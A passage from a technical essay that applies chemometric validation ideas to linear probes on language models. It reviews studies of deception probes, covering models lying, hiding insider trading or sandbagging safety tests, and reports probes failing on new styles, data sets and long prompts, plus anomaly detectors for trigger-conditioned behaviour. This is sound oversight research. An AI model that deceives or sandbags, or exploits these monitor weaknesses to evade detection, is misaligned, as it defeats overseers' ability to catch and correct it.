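with one term for each training text. For the lie probe, that would be 960 terms. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite probe directions as weighted sums of as few as 10 activations without losing performance on the task. A researcher can read ten texts and form a hypothesis about what they have in common. But collinearity presumably affects this method too, since ten other texts may give nearly the same direction.

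### Rotated components

A PLS model with several components gives each sample several scores, and researchers often rotate the components to make them easier to name. Varimax, a common method, rotates the axes so that, as far as possible, each has a few large entries and many small ones. With word vectors, for example, the words with large entries on one axis might mostly be about illness.

Rotation does not change the predictions. If $T$ holds the scores, $\beta$ their regression coefficients and $Q$ is a rotation, the new scores are $TQ$ and the new coefficients $Q^\top\beta$, so

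$$(TQ)(Q^\top\beta)=T\beta.$$

If a test showed that the original components jointly predict the outcome better than chance, the rotated components do too. But Lenartowicz and Plisiecki stress that this result applies only to the components together, so it doesn't provide a $p$-value for any single rotated component.

Suppose the first of two components, $t_1$, predicts the outcome and the second, $t_2$, is noise, and both have the same variance. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

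$$u_1=\frac{t_1+t_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{t_1-t_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both new axes correlate with the outcome, each at about 71% of the strength of $t_1$. A researcher who gave them different names might report two predictive concepts when the data contain only one. A different rotation could move all the predictive information onto one axis without changing the joint $p$-value.

For claims about single components, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki test the unrotated components in the order PLS extracts them and stop at the first that is not significant. The procedure can keep a false component only if it rejects the first true null hypothesis it reaches, so it needs no further correction for multiple tests. They prove this for a single split into training and test data, provided the test meets its assumptions. For their more powerful test, which averages over many splits, they rely on simulations.

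A second component can be significant without representing a second concept. In the first two-channel example, PLS needs two components to reach the weights (1, −1). The second component clearly improves the prediction, but only by cancelling the disturbance.

### Decodable and used

The methods so far describe the probe and its data, but they do not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a common mismatch between measurement and claim, in which researchers show that a concept is linearly decodable but report that the network computes it.

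If networks used what probes can decode, we might expect those with more decodable syntax to do better on tests of syntax. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its main probe learns a linear map of the activations that makes the squared distance between two words match the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. The probe's score is the share of the tree's links it recovers.

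The BLiMP benchmark tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, such as "The dogs bark" over "The dogs barks". It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Across the 32 models, this probe score explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.117). A second syntax probe gave a similar result, and a third showed no relation.

Agarwal and colleagues then looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately. After correction for multiple tests, only one, whether words like "herself" match the person they refer to, had a significant relation with a syntax probe. They are cautious about this result because the score of a control probe, trained to recover similarities between words without using syntax, correlated strongly with accuracy on irregular word forms. A high correlation on one phenomenon is therefore weak evidence that the models use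 the syntax a probe finds.

The overall result does not rule out a moderate relation. The estimated slope was 0.133, and its $p$-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a model whose probe recovered 10 percentage points more of the links would score 3 points higher on BLiMP. The many differences between models besides syntax could also hide a relation that exists within each model.

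The researchers also made a more direct comparison using single sentences. For some of the hardest tests, they checked whether the probe recovered the link that mattered, such as the link from subject to verb. The probe's success matched the model's only 40–60% of the time. This is better evidence against using probe accuracy to predict behaviour, but it can't show whether a model uses a particular direction, because the researchers did not change the activations.

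### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by intervening on the activations, which chemists cannot do with a spectrum. *Ablation* removes a direction to see whether the behaviour disappears, and *steering* adds one to see whether the behaviour appears. The difference between weights and patterns matters for both methods too.

The usual ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's weights,

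$$h'=h-\frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The probe's score is then the same for every text, but the information may still be there. The first two-channel example, with activations $(s+n,\;n)$, shows what different edits leave behind:

| Edit | Activations afterwards |
|---|---|
| Remove the part along the weights (1, −1) | $(s/2+n,\;\; s/2+n)$ |
| Remove the part along the pattern (1, 0) | $(0,\;\; n)$ |
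| Estimate $s$ with the weights and subtract it along the pattern | $(n,\;\; n)$ |

After the first edit, a newly trained probe could still predict the signal with a correlation of 0.45. If the network's behaviour did not change, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the signal. The second edit removes the signal but also removes the disturbance from the first channel, which the network may need for something else. The third removes only the signal. Researchers should train a new probe after any ablation to check what is left.

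Steering with the weights has a similar side effect. Adding (1, −1) to the activations raises $s$ by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1, so either change could cause a change in behaviour. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises $s$ by 1 without changing $n$. This is a theoretical reason to steer with a difference of means even when logistic regression gives the more accurate probe.

Even a clean ablation can miss a direction that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour. If the researcher blocks one, another can take over and the output stays the same.

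Interventions can also wrongly suggest that the network uses a direction. Patching, a common method, replaces the part of the activations along some direction with the corresponding part from another text. According to the same paper, this can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use for the concept. In an invented example, the first of two neurons is 1 for lies and −1 for true sentences, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but later layers would respond if it changed. The direction (1, 1) separates lies from true sentences perfectly, because the second neuron adds nothing to the score. Patching along it from a true sentence into a lie changes the activations from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output changes because later layers respond to the second neuron, even though they ignore the neuron that distinguishes lies from true sentences.

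Steering too strongly can push activations outside their normal range, which may be why much of Zolfaghari's steered text became repetitive. A control with random directions of the same length helps separate this general disruption from a specific effect. In Sahoo and colleagues' study, random directions corrected about four-fifths as many wrong answers as the probe's direction, so most of the apparent effect did not depend on the direction. Balcells and colleagues' intervention was more convincing because it tested opposite predictions for the right probabilities and for unrelated ones.

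The lie-probe team could remove the probe's direction while the model is instructed to lie, and count the false answers. It should repeat this with random directions and check that the model still answers unrelated questions correctly. If only removing the probe's direction reduces the number of lies, the model probably uses that direction to lie. But the model might use the same direction to follow unusual instructions in general. The team can test this by removing it while the model is instructed to answer like a sea captain. If the model stops talking like one, the direction is not specific to lying.

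## Testing on data from elsewhere

Egg whites change as eggs age, and researchers tried to measure freshness from near-infrared spectra recorded over several days. Tenfold cross-validation and a random split both suggested that this was possible. When the researchers held out whole measuring days, they found that the spectra could not predict freshness. *The importance of choosing the right validation strategy in inverse modelling* (2010) warns that PLS and similar methods easily find correlations that come from the measurement protocol and will not last.

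Holding out days is a grouped split, like holding out whole conversations. It can't test the effect of changing anything that stayed the same every day, such as the instrument or the protocol. For that, chemists use external validation, which tests the finished model, unchanged, on data collected independently of the training data. Ideally, the new samples come from another laboratory, instrument and season. The lie probe's 60 conversations all share one team's wording of the instruction, taste in topics and labelling rule, so every fold of a cross-validation shares them too.

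### Why more folds do not help

Suppose a moisture calibration makes a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each sample, and each laboratory also shifts its readings by a constant amount, which varies between laboratories with standard deviation $\tau$. A model fitted in one laboratory absorbs that laboratory's shift into its intercept, so its cross-validated error is about $\sigma$. In a new laboratory, the intercept still corrects for the old shift while the readings contain a new one, and the typical error is

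$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+2\tau^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.3$ and $\tau=0.5$ percentage points of moisture, cross-validation gives an error of 0.3, but users elsewhere would see errors of about 0.77. Another thousand samples from the first laboratory would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise but provide no information about $\tau$, because they all share the same shift.

Esbensen and Geladi (2010), in *Principles of Proper Validation*, object to cross-validation mainly because it imitates a test set but leaves out the variation that a second round of sampling would bring. They accept only test set validation and want chemists to stop validating by resampling, or at least to disclose what it omits.

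They partly exempt models that predict a compound's properties from its structure, presumably because a computer calculates their inputs and nobody has to sample a physical material. A computer also calculates a probe's activations, but somebody still has to choose which conversations to collect, and that choice is the lie probe's main risk.

### The dispute over q²

Chemists who modelled biological activity from structure usually judged a model by $q^2$, which is the $Q^2$ of the earlier sections with one compound left out at a time. Many took a value above 0.5 as proof that the model could predict. Golbraikh and Tropsha (2002), in *Beware of q2!*, tested this on several data sets with models that predict a compound's activity from the most similar compounds. A model's $q^2$ did not correlate with its accuracy on the test set in any of the data sets. Tropsha (2010), in *Best practices for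 developing predictive QSAR models*, adds that only a small fraction of the models with a $q^2$ above 0.6 also had an $r^2$ above 0.6 on the test set.

Golbraikh and Tropsha conclude that a high $q^2$ is necessary but not sufficient for high predictive power. If the two were uncorrelated, a high $q^2$ wouldn't even be necessary. However, Tropsha's plot of the result covers only models with a $q^2$ of 0.5 or more, and differences among models that have passed such a threshold may be mostly luck.

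"External" also has a weaker meaning here than in the moisture example. In Tropsha's recommended workflow, the external set is part of the original data, which the chemist sets aside at the start and keeps separate from the test set used to choose among models. If the 2002 test sets were set aside in a similar way, the models failed without any change of laboratory, which would point to overfitting and selection rather than to new conditions.

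External scores can also be misleading. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.8 with the measured values on ten new compounds, so $r^2$ is 0.64. The 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.95 for the correlation and 0.12 to 0.90 for $r^2$. With test sets this small, many good models would fall below an $r^2$ of 0.6 by chance. A cross-validated score from 100 compounds is much steadier, but it estimates performance under the old conditions. A team that can get only a few outside samples should therefore report both scores, with an interval for each, and not treat a small difference between them as a failure.

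An external $Q^2$ usually divides the squared errors by the spread of the outcomes in the external set, so equally accurate predictions score higher when those outcomes vary more. With a typical error of 0.5, the score is 0.75 if the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.94 if they have a standard deviation of 2. Todeschini, Ballabio and Grisoni (2016), in *Beware of Unreliable Q2!*, compared several formulas for external $Q^2$ and found theoretical flaws in all but one, which divides by the spread of the training outcomes instead.

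Predictions can be useless even when their correlation with the measured values is near 1. In one of Tropsha's examples, $r^2$ is 0.98, but the measured values rise by only about 0.3 for each unit increase in the predictions. Tropsha therefore also requires the line through the origin to fit well and to have a slope close to 1. AUROC has the same weakness because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in a new data set is higher by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold flags many more honest answers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* warns that a mismatch between the training data and the data a detector is used on can produce too many false flags for anyone to review.

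### What official standards ask for

The US drug regulator's guidance on near-infrared methods, the FDA's *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021), does not accept internal validation as a substitute for external validation. It recommends external samples that:

- span a suitable range of operating conditions, including those expected in commercial production
- are independent of the samples used for calibration and internal validation
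- are numerous enough for statistically meaningful results
- come from production at the intended commercial scale, or represent it.

If the error on these samples differs significantly from the calibration error, the manufacturer should investigate the cause and correct it. For methods that identify a substance, the FDA suggests negative controls with similar spectra, such as placebos. The guidance is not legally binding.

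The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has similar rules for models that predict the effects of chemicals from their structure. Its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) call for measures of fit, robustness and predictivity. According to the notes, fit and robustness are internal performance, and external validation determines predictivity. The notes also state that further work is needed on what counts as external validation, which was the unsettled point in the $q^2$ dispute. A later framework, OECD (2023), turned the principles into a checklist for assessing models.

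*Standard Practice for Validation of Empirically Derived Multivariate Calibrations*, published by the standards body ASTM, compares the calibration with an accepted reference method. It also defines a "validation space", the region that the independent validation samples occupy. Under this definition, a chemist can call a calibration valid only for samples like those tested.

A probing team can follow most of this, but it has no accepted reference method for lying, whereas a laboratory assay has a known accuracy. Whether a false answer is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, and the team has to infer that from the model's other answers or its written reasoning. An external set can therefore have worse labels than the training data, which may partly explain a low score on it.

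### Deception probes on other data sets

One early result on outside data was encouraging. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple data, either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic scenarios in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests (sandbagging). The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers.

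*Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces those AUROCs from the published scores and reports a similar test on five smaller models (1 to 9 billion parameters). It uses three of the data sets (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging), training a probe on each and testing it on the other two. Within a data set, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across data sets, the mean AUROC over 30 tests was 0.468.

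That mean combines two different failures. Probes trained on role-playing ranked the sandbagging answers the wrong way round in all five models, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52, so most of those probes were of little use on the new data. Reversing the sign would correct the first group, but knowing to do so would require labelled examples from the new data set.

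However, the post reuses text from the 70B model, so the small models' activations came from reading another model's lies. The failure may not carry over to a model that is lying itself, and it does not contradict the original result.

A probe can fail on new data because the activations there lack the information or because it reads the wrong direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) separates the two by also training probes on the new data, using 100 principal components:

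| Outside data set | Probe trained elsewhere | Probe trained on this data set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insider trading, "confirm" version | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, "report" version | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The information was there, but the original probe's direction did not carry over. The researchers also had a language model read the texts with the highest and lowest scores on each component and judge which components looked like a general form of deception. They then trained a probe on the original data using only those components. This closed 78% of the gap to the best selection on the second data set but only 25% on sandbagging. The best selection used labels from the new data, so it is an upper limit and not a usable method. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* infers from the examples that the original probes relied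 heavily on surface features of their training data.

Testing a probe on a new topic shows only whether it depends on the topic. *Rift* (2026) reports probes that transferred between lies about different subjects, such as geography and science, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. But the prompts shared one template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected the template rather than the lies.

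### The Gemma 3 study

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, looked for the cause of such failures in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main data set consists of factual questions with an instruction to answer honestly or falsely. At the best layer, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every size. Kumar then changed the style of the prompts in eight ways, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm, and also trained new probes on four of these styles. These are the mean AUROCs:

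| Training data | Tested on | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral style | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral plus four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Before the extra training, the larger model's probe was slightly better on neutral text but no better than guessing on the eight styles. Kumar attributes this failure to the narrow training data rather than the model's size, because adding a few styles to the training data fixed it. However, all the styles came from one list, so the fix covers a known kind of change. The test does not show that a probe trained on pirate and poet styles would recognise a different kind of lie.

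The probes transferred poorly between kinds of deception. Kumar's other data sets consist of role-playing and of answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. According to the LessWrong post, AUROCs between data sets went as low as 0.147. This might have happened because the best layer for detecting deception differs between data sets, so Kumar also retrained the probes on the old data at the layer that worked best for the new data. This made transfer slightly worse, by 0.048 for the 12B model and 0.028 for the 27B model.

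Kumar also tested whether the probes merely measured the model's uncertainty about its next word. The correlation between the probes' scores and uncertainty was at most 0.454, and removing the part of the scores that uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004, so uncertainty is unlikely to explain the probes' performance.

The argument against a single deception direction is weaker. Kumar found that a probe restricted to the first principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five components had at least 0.90. But a linear classifier on five components still uses one direction, a weighted sum of the five. The result shows that the direction of greatest variation is not the best one for detecting deception, as expected. The failed transfer between data sets is much better evidence that no one direction works everywhere.

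Some of the labels may also be wrong. Kumar acknowledges that in 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction. If so, these labels have the same fault as the lie-probe team's. A perfect lie detector would then have an AUROC of only about 0.80 to 0.86, so a probe that reaches 0.998 must be detecting mostly the instruction. The probe that the style changes broke and the extra styles repaired may therefore have been an instruction detector.

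### More capacity, more data

More powerful detectors also do worse on kinds of data they weren't trained on, so the simplicity of linear probes may not be the only problem. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic collected lies in 12 settings and fine-tuned whole language models to recognise their own lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but was about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The models had produced these lies themselves, so text written by others cannot explain the gap.

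The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested lie detectors on 31 models that lied because a prompt gave them a reason to, and on 13 models that researchers had trained to lie. In the first group, the detectors did better on more capable models. In the second, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. This matters for the lie probe because its training data contain only instructed lies.

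More training data seem to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 28 families of honest and deceptive examples and tested them on 14 separate scenarios. Going from 39,000 to about 153,000 training examples raised the AUROC in all 12 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the increase excluded zero in nine of them. But they added examples only within the same 28 families, so the experiment does not show how much more a new family would have helped.

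Outside data can also become less independent when researchers use them to choose a probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* used 50 examples from each of three evaluation data sets to find the probe that did best on average. This makes those three less independent than the other seven, even though the examples were held out. For another comparison, the researchers ran every probe on each data set and reported the best score for each. These scores are useful upper limits, but a user with unlabelled data could not tell which probe would do best.

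### What Google learned from Gemini

Google's researchers met the same problem when they built probes for a product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training prompts were short, but users can submit prompts of up to about a million tokens. The researchers therefore hid attack requests in long stretches of computer code. These are some of the error rates:

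| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention, short training prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention, long training prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
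| Attention in ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |

The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short request barely changes the result when there are hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight, but a long enough prompt still dilutes the request. For example, if a request has 50 tokens, each with 100 times the weight of a harmless one, it gets 83% of the total weight among 1,000 harmless tokens but only 0.6% among 900,000.

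Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. The maximum of many noisy scores rises with the number of scores, just as the best of many probes looks better when more are tried. With independent noise, the maximum is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean for 10,000 tokens and 4.9 for a million. The second probe in the table also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so its low rate of missed attacks there is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless conversations.

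As a compromise, the windowed probe computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest. It handled long prompts almost as well as the attention probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train. Kramár and colleagues singled out the windowed probe after seeing the test results, so its figures are slightly optimistic, but several similar designs did about as well. No design solved every problem, and the windowed probe still missed three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones, although its training data included multi-turn conversations.

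Kramár and colleagues also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median starting point, this reduced the weighted test error by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design reduced it by 0.039. The starting point with the lowest test error was often much better than the one they chose, so the validation data did not reliably identify the best probe for the new conditions. The lie-probe team can ignore this source of variation because logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution.

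### An external set for the lie probe

The team should fix the layer, position, weights and threshold before anyone collects the external data. It should then change as many of the shared conditions as it can:

| | Training data | External set |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | The team | 12 people who have not seen the team's conversations |
| Topics | The team's choice | Topics from the intended use |
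| Reason to lie | One instruction | Each author's own wording, and situations that tempt the model to lie without an instruction |
| Honest examples | No special instruction | Odd but harmless instructions, and honest talk about lying |
| Labels | One per conversation | One per sentence, from people who cannot see the probe's scores |

The number of conversations determines how precise the result can be. If each has 20 sentences, with the same correlation within conversations as before and a true accuracy of 80%, the approximate 95% intervals are:

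| Conversations | Equivalent independent sentences | Interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 36 | 67–93% |
| 30 | 90 | 72–88% |
| 60 | 179 | 74–86% |
| 240 | 716 | 77–83% |

These intervals apply to new conversations by the same authors. To say something about other authors, the team has to include the variation between them. If accuracy differs from author to author with standard deviation $\tau$, the variance of the overall score is

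$$\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $K$ is the number of authors, $\sigma^2$ the variance for one sentence and $n_{\text{eff}}$ the equivalent number of independent sentences. Suppose $\tau$ is 8 percentage points and the team can afford 60 conversations. With three authors writing 20 each, the standard error is 5.5 points. The team would have to estimate it from only three author averages, which widens the 95% interval to about 24 points either side. With 12 authors writing five each, the interval is about 8 points either side. The number of conversations is the same, so the team should clearly prefer more authors.

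If one conversation in 100 contains a lie in real use, a realistic sample of 60 would probably contain none. The team can make half of the authors' 60 conversations deceptive to measure how many lies the probe catches, and collect 300 ordinary honest conversations to measure false alarms. It should report results on the authors' 30 honest conversations separately, because these are deliberately difficult and much rarer in real use.

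Suppose the probe flags 24 of the 30 deceptive conversations and 3 of the 300 ordinary ones. It catches 80% of the deceptive conversations, with an interval of 61–92%, and its false-alarm rate is 1%, with an interval of 0.2–2.9%. If one conversation in 100 were deceptive, about 45% of the probe's alarms would be correct. Even if the detection rate is exactly 80%, that share could be anywhere from 22% to 80%, depending on where the false-alarm rate falls in its interval. Adding ordinary conversations to the test set would narrow this range, and they are the easiest kind to collect.

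An AUROC would not reveal this. The probe for false statements by AI agents in *AgentDecept* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.979, within the range that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive episodes at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral steps. At a threshold that flagged at most 1%, it caught 18.9%, compared with 95–99% in the earlier study.

If the lie probe fails on the external set, the team can train a new probe on those conversations to find out whether the activations contain the information. It can also add the conversations to the training data, as Kumar did with the four styles. Either use makes the conversations part of model building, so the team needs conversations from another group of authors to test the repaired probe.

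## Checking new inputs and recalibrating when the model changes

A model's applicability domain is the range of inputs for which tests have shown that its predictions hold. In routine use, a calibration can receive inputs outside this range because a sample is unfamiliar or because the instrument has changed. Chemists check every new spectrum for signs of an unfamiliar sample, and they have several ways to correct for instrument changes. The correction methods carry over to probes better than the check does.

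### Two distances for a new spectrum

A calibration model returns a number for any spectrum, even that of an empty cup. To judge whether a spectrum resembles the calibration samples, chemists describe those samples by $A$ components and split each new mean-centred spectrum into

$$x=t_1p_1+\dots+t_Ap_A+e,$$

where the $p_a$ are orthogonal directions of length 1, the $t_a$ are the scores and $e$ is the remainder. They then compute

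$$T^2=\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{t_a^2}{s_a^2},\qquad Q=\lVert e\rVert^2,$$

with $s_a$ the standard deviation of score $a$ among the calibration samples. Hotelling's $T^2$ measures how far the spectrum lies from the average within the components. The Q residual is its squared distance from them.

In an invented example, a moisture calibration uses three wavelengths and one component, $p=(2/3,\,2/3,\,1/3)$. The scores of its 50 calibration samples have a standard deviation of 3, and it predicts a moisture of $10+0.5t$ per cent. Absorbances are in hundredths above the average:

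| New sample | Absorbances | $t$ | Prediction | $T^2$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 11.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Contaminated | (4, 0, 1) | 3 | 11.5% | 1 | 8 |
| Very wet | (8, 8, 4) | 12 | 16% | 16 | 0 |

The contaminated sample gets an ordinary prediction because the model uses only $t$. The component accounts for (2, 2, 1) of the sample's spectrum and leaves a residual of (2, −2, 0), so $Q$ is 8. The very wet sample has the right pattern but lies four standard deviations from the average, so the model is extrapolating.

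If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% limit for $T^2$ is

$$\frac{A(n^2-1)}{n(n-A)}\,F_{0.95}(A,\,n-A),$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration samples and $F_{0.95}$ is the 95th percentile of an $F$ distribution. Here the limit is about 4.1. For $Q$, a chemist can use the value that 95% of ordinary samples stay below. Some laboratories are more lenient. *SVR Chemometrics to Quantify β-Lactoglobulin and α-Lactalbumin in Milk Using MIR* describes 99% limits on both distances.

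A 95% limit flags one ordinary sample in 20, so an operator should first repack and rescan a flagged sample. This will remove some faults, such as air bubbles. In *Partial Least Squares, Experimental Design, and Near-Infrared Spectrophotometry for the Remote Quantification*, researchers introduced air bubbles on purpose, and $T^2$ flagged the affected spectra. If the flag remains, the operator should withhold the prediction and send the sample to the laboratory. The remainder $e$ shows which wavelengths are unusual and may help identify the cause.

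### Checks against the laboratory

Neither distance can detect every wrong prediction. A contaminant that absorbs in the same 2:2:1 pattern as water would raise the predicted moisture and leave $Q$ at zero. So chemists also send some unflagged samples to the laboratory at regular intervals and compare the results with the predictions. If the errors usually have a standard deviation of $s$, the average error on $n$ samples should stay within about $\pm\,t_{0.975,\,n-1}\,s/\sqrt n$. With ten samples and $s=0.3$ percentage points of moisture, an average error beyond 0.21 points suggests that the calibration has drifted.

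A new calibration usually needs more samples added for years. Dardenne, Sinnaeve and Baeten (2000), in *Multivariate calibration and chemometrics for near infrared spectroscopy*, tested successive versions of a starch calibration for maize on the harvests that followed. The 1990 version, with 198 samples, had a typical error of 2.80 on later harvests, and 22% of the new samples had a Mahalanobis distance (closely related to $T^2$) above 3. The 1994 version, with 1,125 samples, had an error of 1.89, and 10% of the new samples exceeded that distance. Cross-validation did not show this improvement, since its error was 1.69 for the first version and 1.74 for the last. Some of the improvement may come from the difference in test sets, which covered five years of harvests for the first version but only the 1995 harvest for the last.

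### When the instrument changes

A calibration may err on a second spectrometer whose lamp, detector or wavelength scale differs slightly. The same can happen on one instrument as it ages. Making the old calibration usable again is called calibration transfer, and chemists have three main ways to do it:

- **Slope and bias correction.** Measure some samples with known values on the new instrument and replace each prediction $\hat y$ by $a+b\hat y$.
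- **Direct standardization.** Scan the same samples on both instruments and estimate a matrix $F$ for which $X_{\text{new}}F\approx X_{\text{old}}$. The old calibration can then use the converted spectra. A piecewise version predicts each wavelength from only a few neighbouring ones on the other instrument.
- **Adding samples.** Measure samples with known values on the new instrument, add them to the calibration data and refit.

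Slope and bias correction takes the least work, but it changes only the final predicted value. If the slope is positive, the samples stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

The effect of changing instruments depends on the task and the model. Sun, Hsiung and Smith (2019), in *Investigation of Direct Model Transferability Using Miniature Near-Infrared Spectrometers*, tested three units of a small spectrometer made by their employer. For drug powders, PLS predictions had errors below 5% of the average value on every unit, including units not used for calibration. Corrections based on eight shared samples helped only slightly and sometimes made predictions worse. In a second task, identifying 46 kinds of plastic, PLS-DA did very well on new pieces measured with the unit used to train it. With another unit, it identified only 80.2% correctly on average, while the best non-linear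 method reached 98.2%.

Larger differences between instruments require more work. Serva, Calore and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchtop to Handheld Systems*, transferred calibrations for butter from a laboratory instrument to three handheld ones. They used 20 butters to map between instruments, 50 for calibration, ten added samples measured on the handheld device, and 19 for testing. Two devices predicted moisture, fat and the main groups of fatty acids well, while the third was less accurate and more erratic. The researchers chose the best of many configurations by their scores on the same 19 test butters, so the reported accuracy is probably optimistic. Their advice to validate each device separately is still sensible.

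Two instruments can give closely matching predictions even when the calibration is useless. Mark and Workman (2007), in *What Can NIR Predict?*, fitted a calibration to 155 drug tablets measured on one instrument and applied it to the same tablets measured on another. The two sets of predictions correlated at 0.990. Mark and Workman then replaced the laboratory values with random numbers and refitted the model. The new predictions were useless, but those from the two instruments still agreed closely, because both instruments measured the same real differences between tablets. They conclude that reference values for a near-infrared calibration should never come from another near-infrared instrument.

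### The two distances on activations

A probing team can compute $T^2$ and $Q$ from activations in the same way, but a large distance is a less reliable warning in neural networks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group of 16 and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group of 16. They estimated the normal range of activations from easy questions with names from the first group. On harder questions with new names, the Mahalanobis distance separated the two behaviours with a mean AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B.

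These averages combine very different results across tasks. For Llama, the mean over all the detectors tested was 0.93 on addition but only 0.53 on judging sentiment. An earlier version of the data used a single name for each behaviour. Detection was mostly easier on that version, probably because the detectors were responding to the name.

One likely difficulty is that a few neurons have far larger values than the rest. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports how these neurons affect another measure, the cosine between corresponding directions in two versions of a model. When the researcher did not rescale the neurons, this cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out.

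In a hypothetical layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons, one has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. The first principal component is the high-variance neuron, which accounts for 71% of the variance. A team that keeps enough components to explain 70% of the variance keeps only this one, so $T^2$ covers a single neuron and $Q$ combines all the others. Scaling every neuron to the same variance avoids this, but it amplifies neurons that contain little except noise.

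Keeping only the largest components can also hide the most informative deviations. According to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), inputs that trigger misbehaviour stand out most in dimensions that hardly vary on normal text. $Q$ includes those dimensions but gives them no extra weight, so larger ordinary variation in other dimensions can mask them. A weighted version, $e^\top\Sigma_e^{-1}e$, divides by the usual variation of the remainder $e$, as measured by its covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$.

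*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) compared the weighted and unweighted versions on features of medical images, using a small neural network instead of principal components. Weighting raised the mean AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.816 to 0.860. However, an unweighted residual from principal components scored 0.850, so weighting may add little to an ordinary $Q$.

The lie-probe team also has fewer training sentences than neurons. If it keeps all 959 possible components, every training sentence has a $Q$ of zero and the same $T^2$, while nearly every new sentence has a positive $Q$. The team should keep far fewer components and set its limits for $Q$ and $T^2$ using conversations that it did not use to compute the components. These can be ordinary unlabelled conversations.

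Sometimes unfamiliar inputs even have smaller distances than familiar ones. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used nine numbers per text to summarise how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer. A classifier trained on these numbers with labelled examples detected hate speech with an AUROC of 0.644. The distance from normal text had an AUROC of 0.444, so hate speech tended to have slightly smaller distances than normal text.

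Saghir explains this by splitting a group's mean squared distance into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared distance}=\text{squared distance of the group's centre}+\text{spread around that centre}.$$

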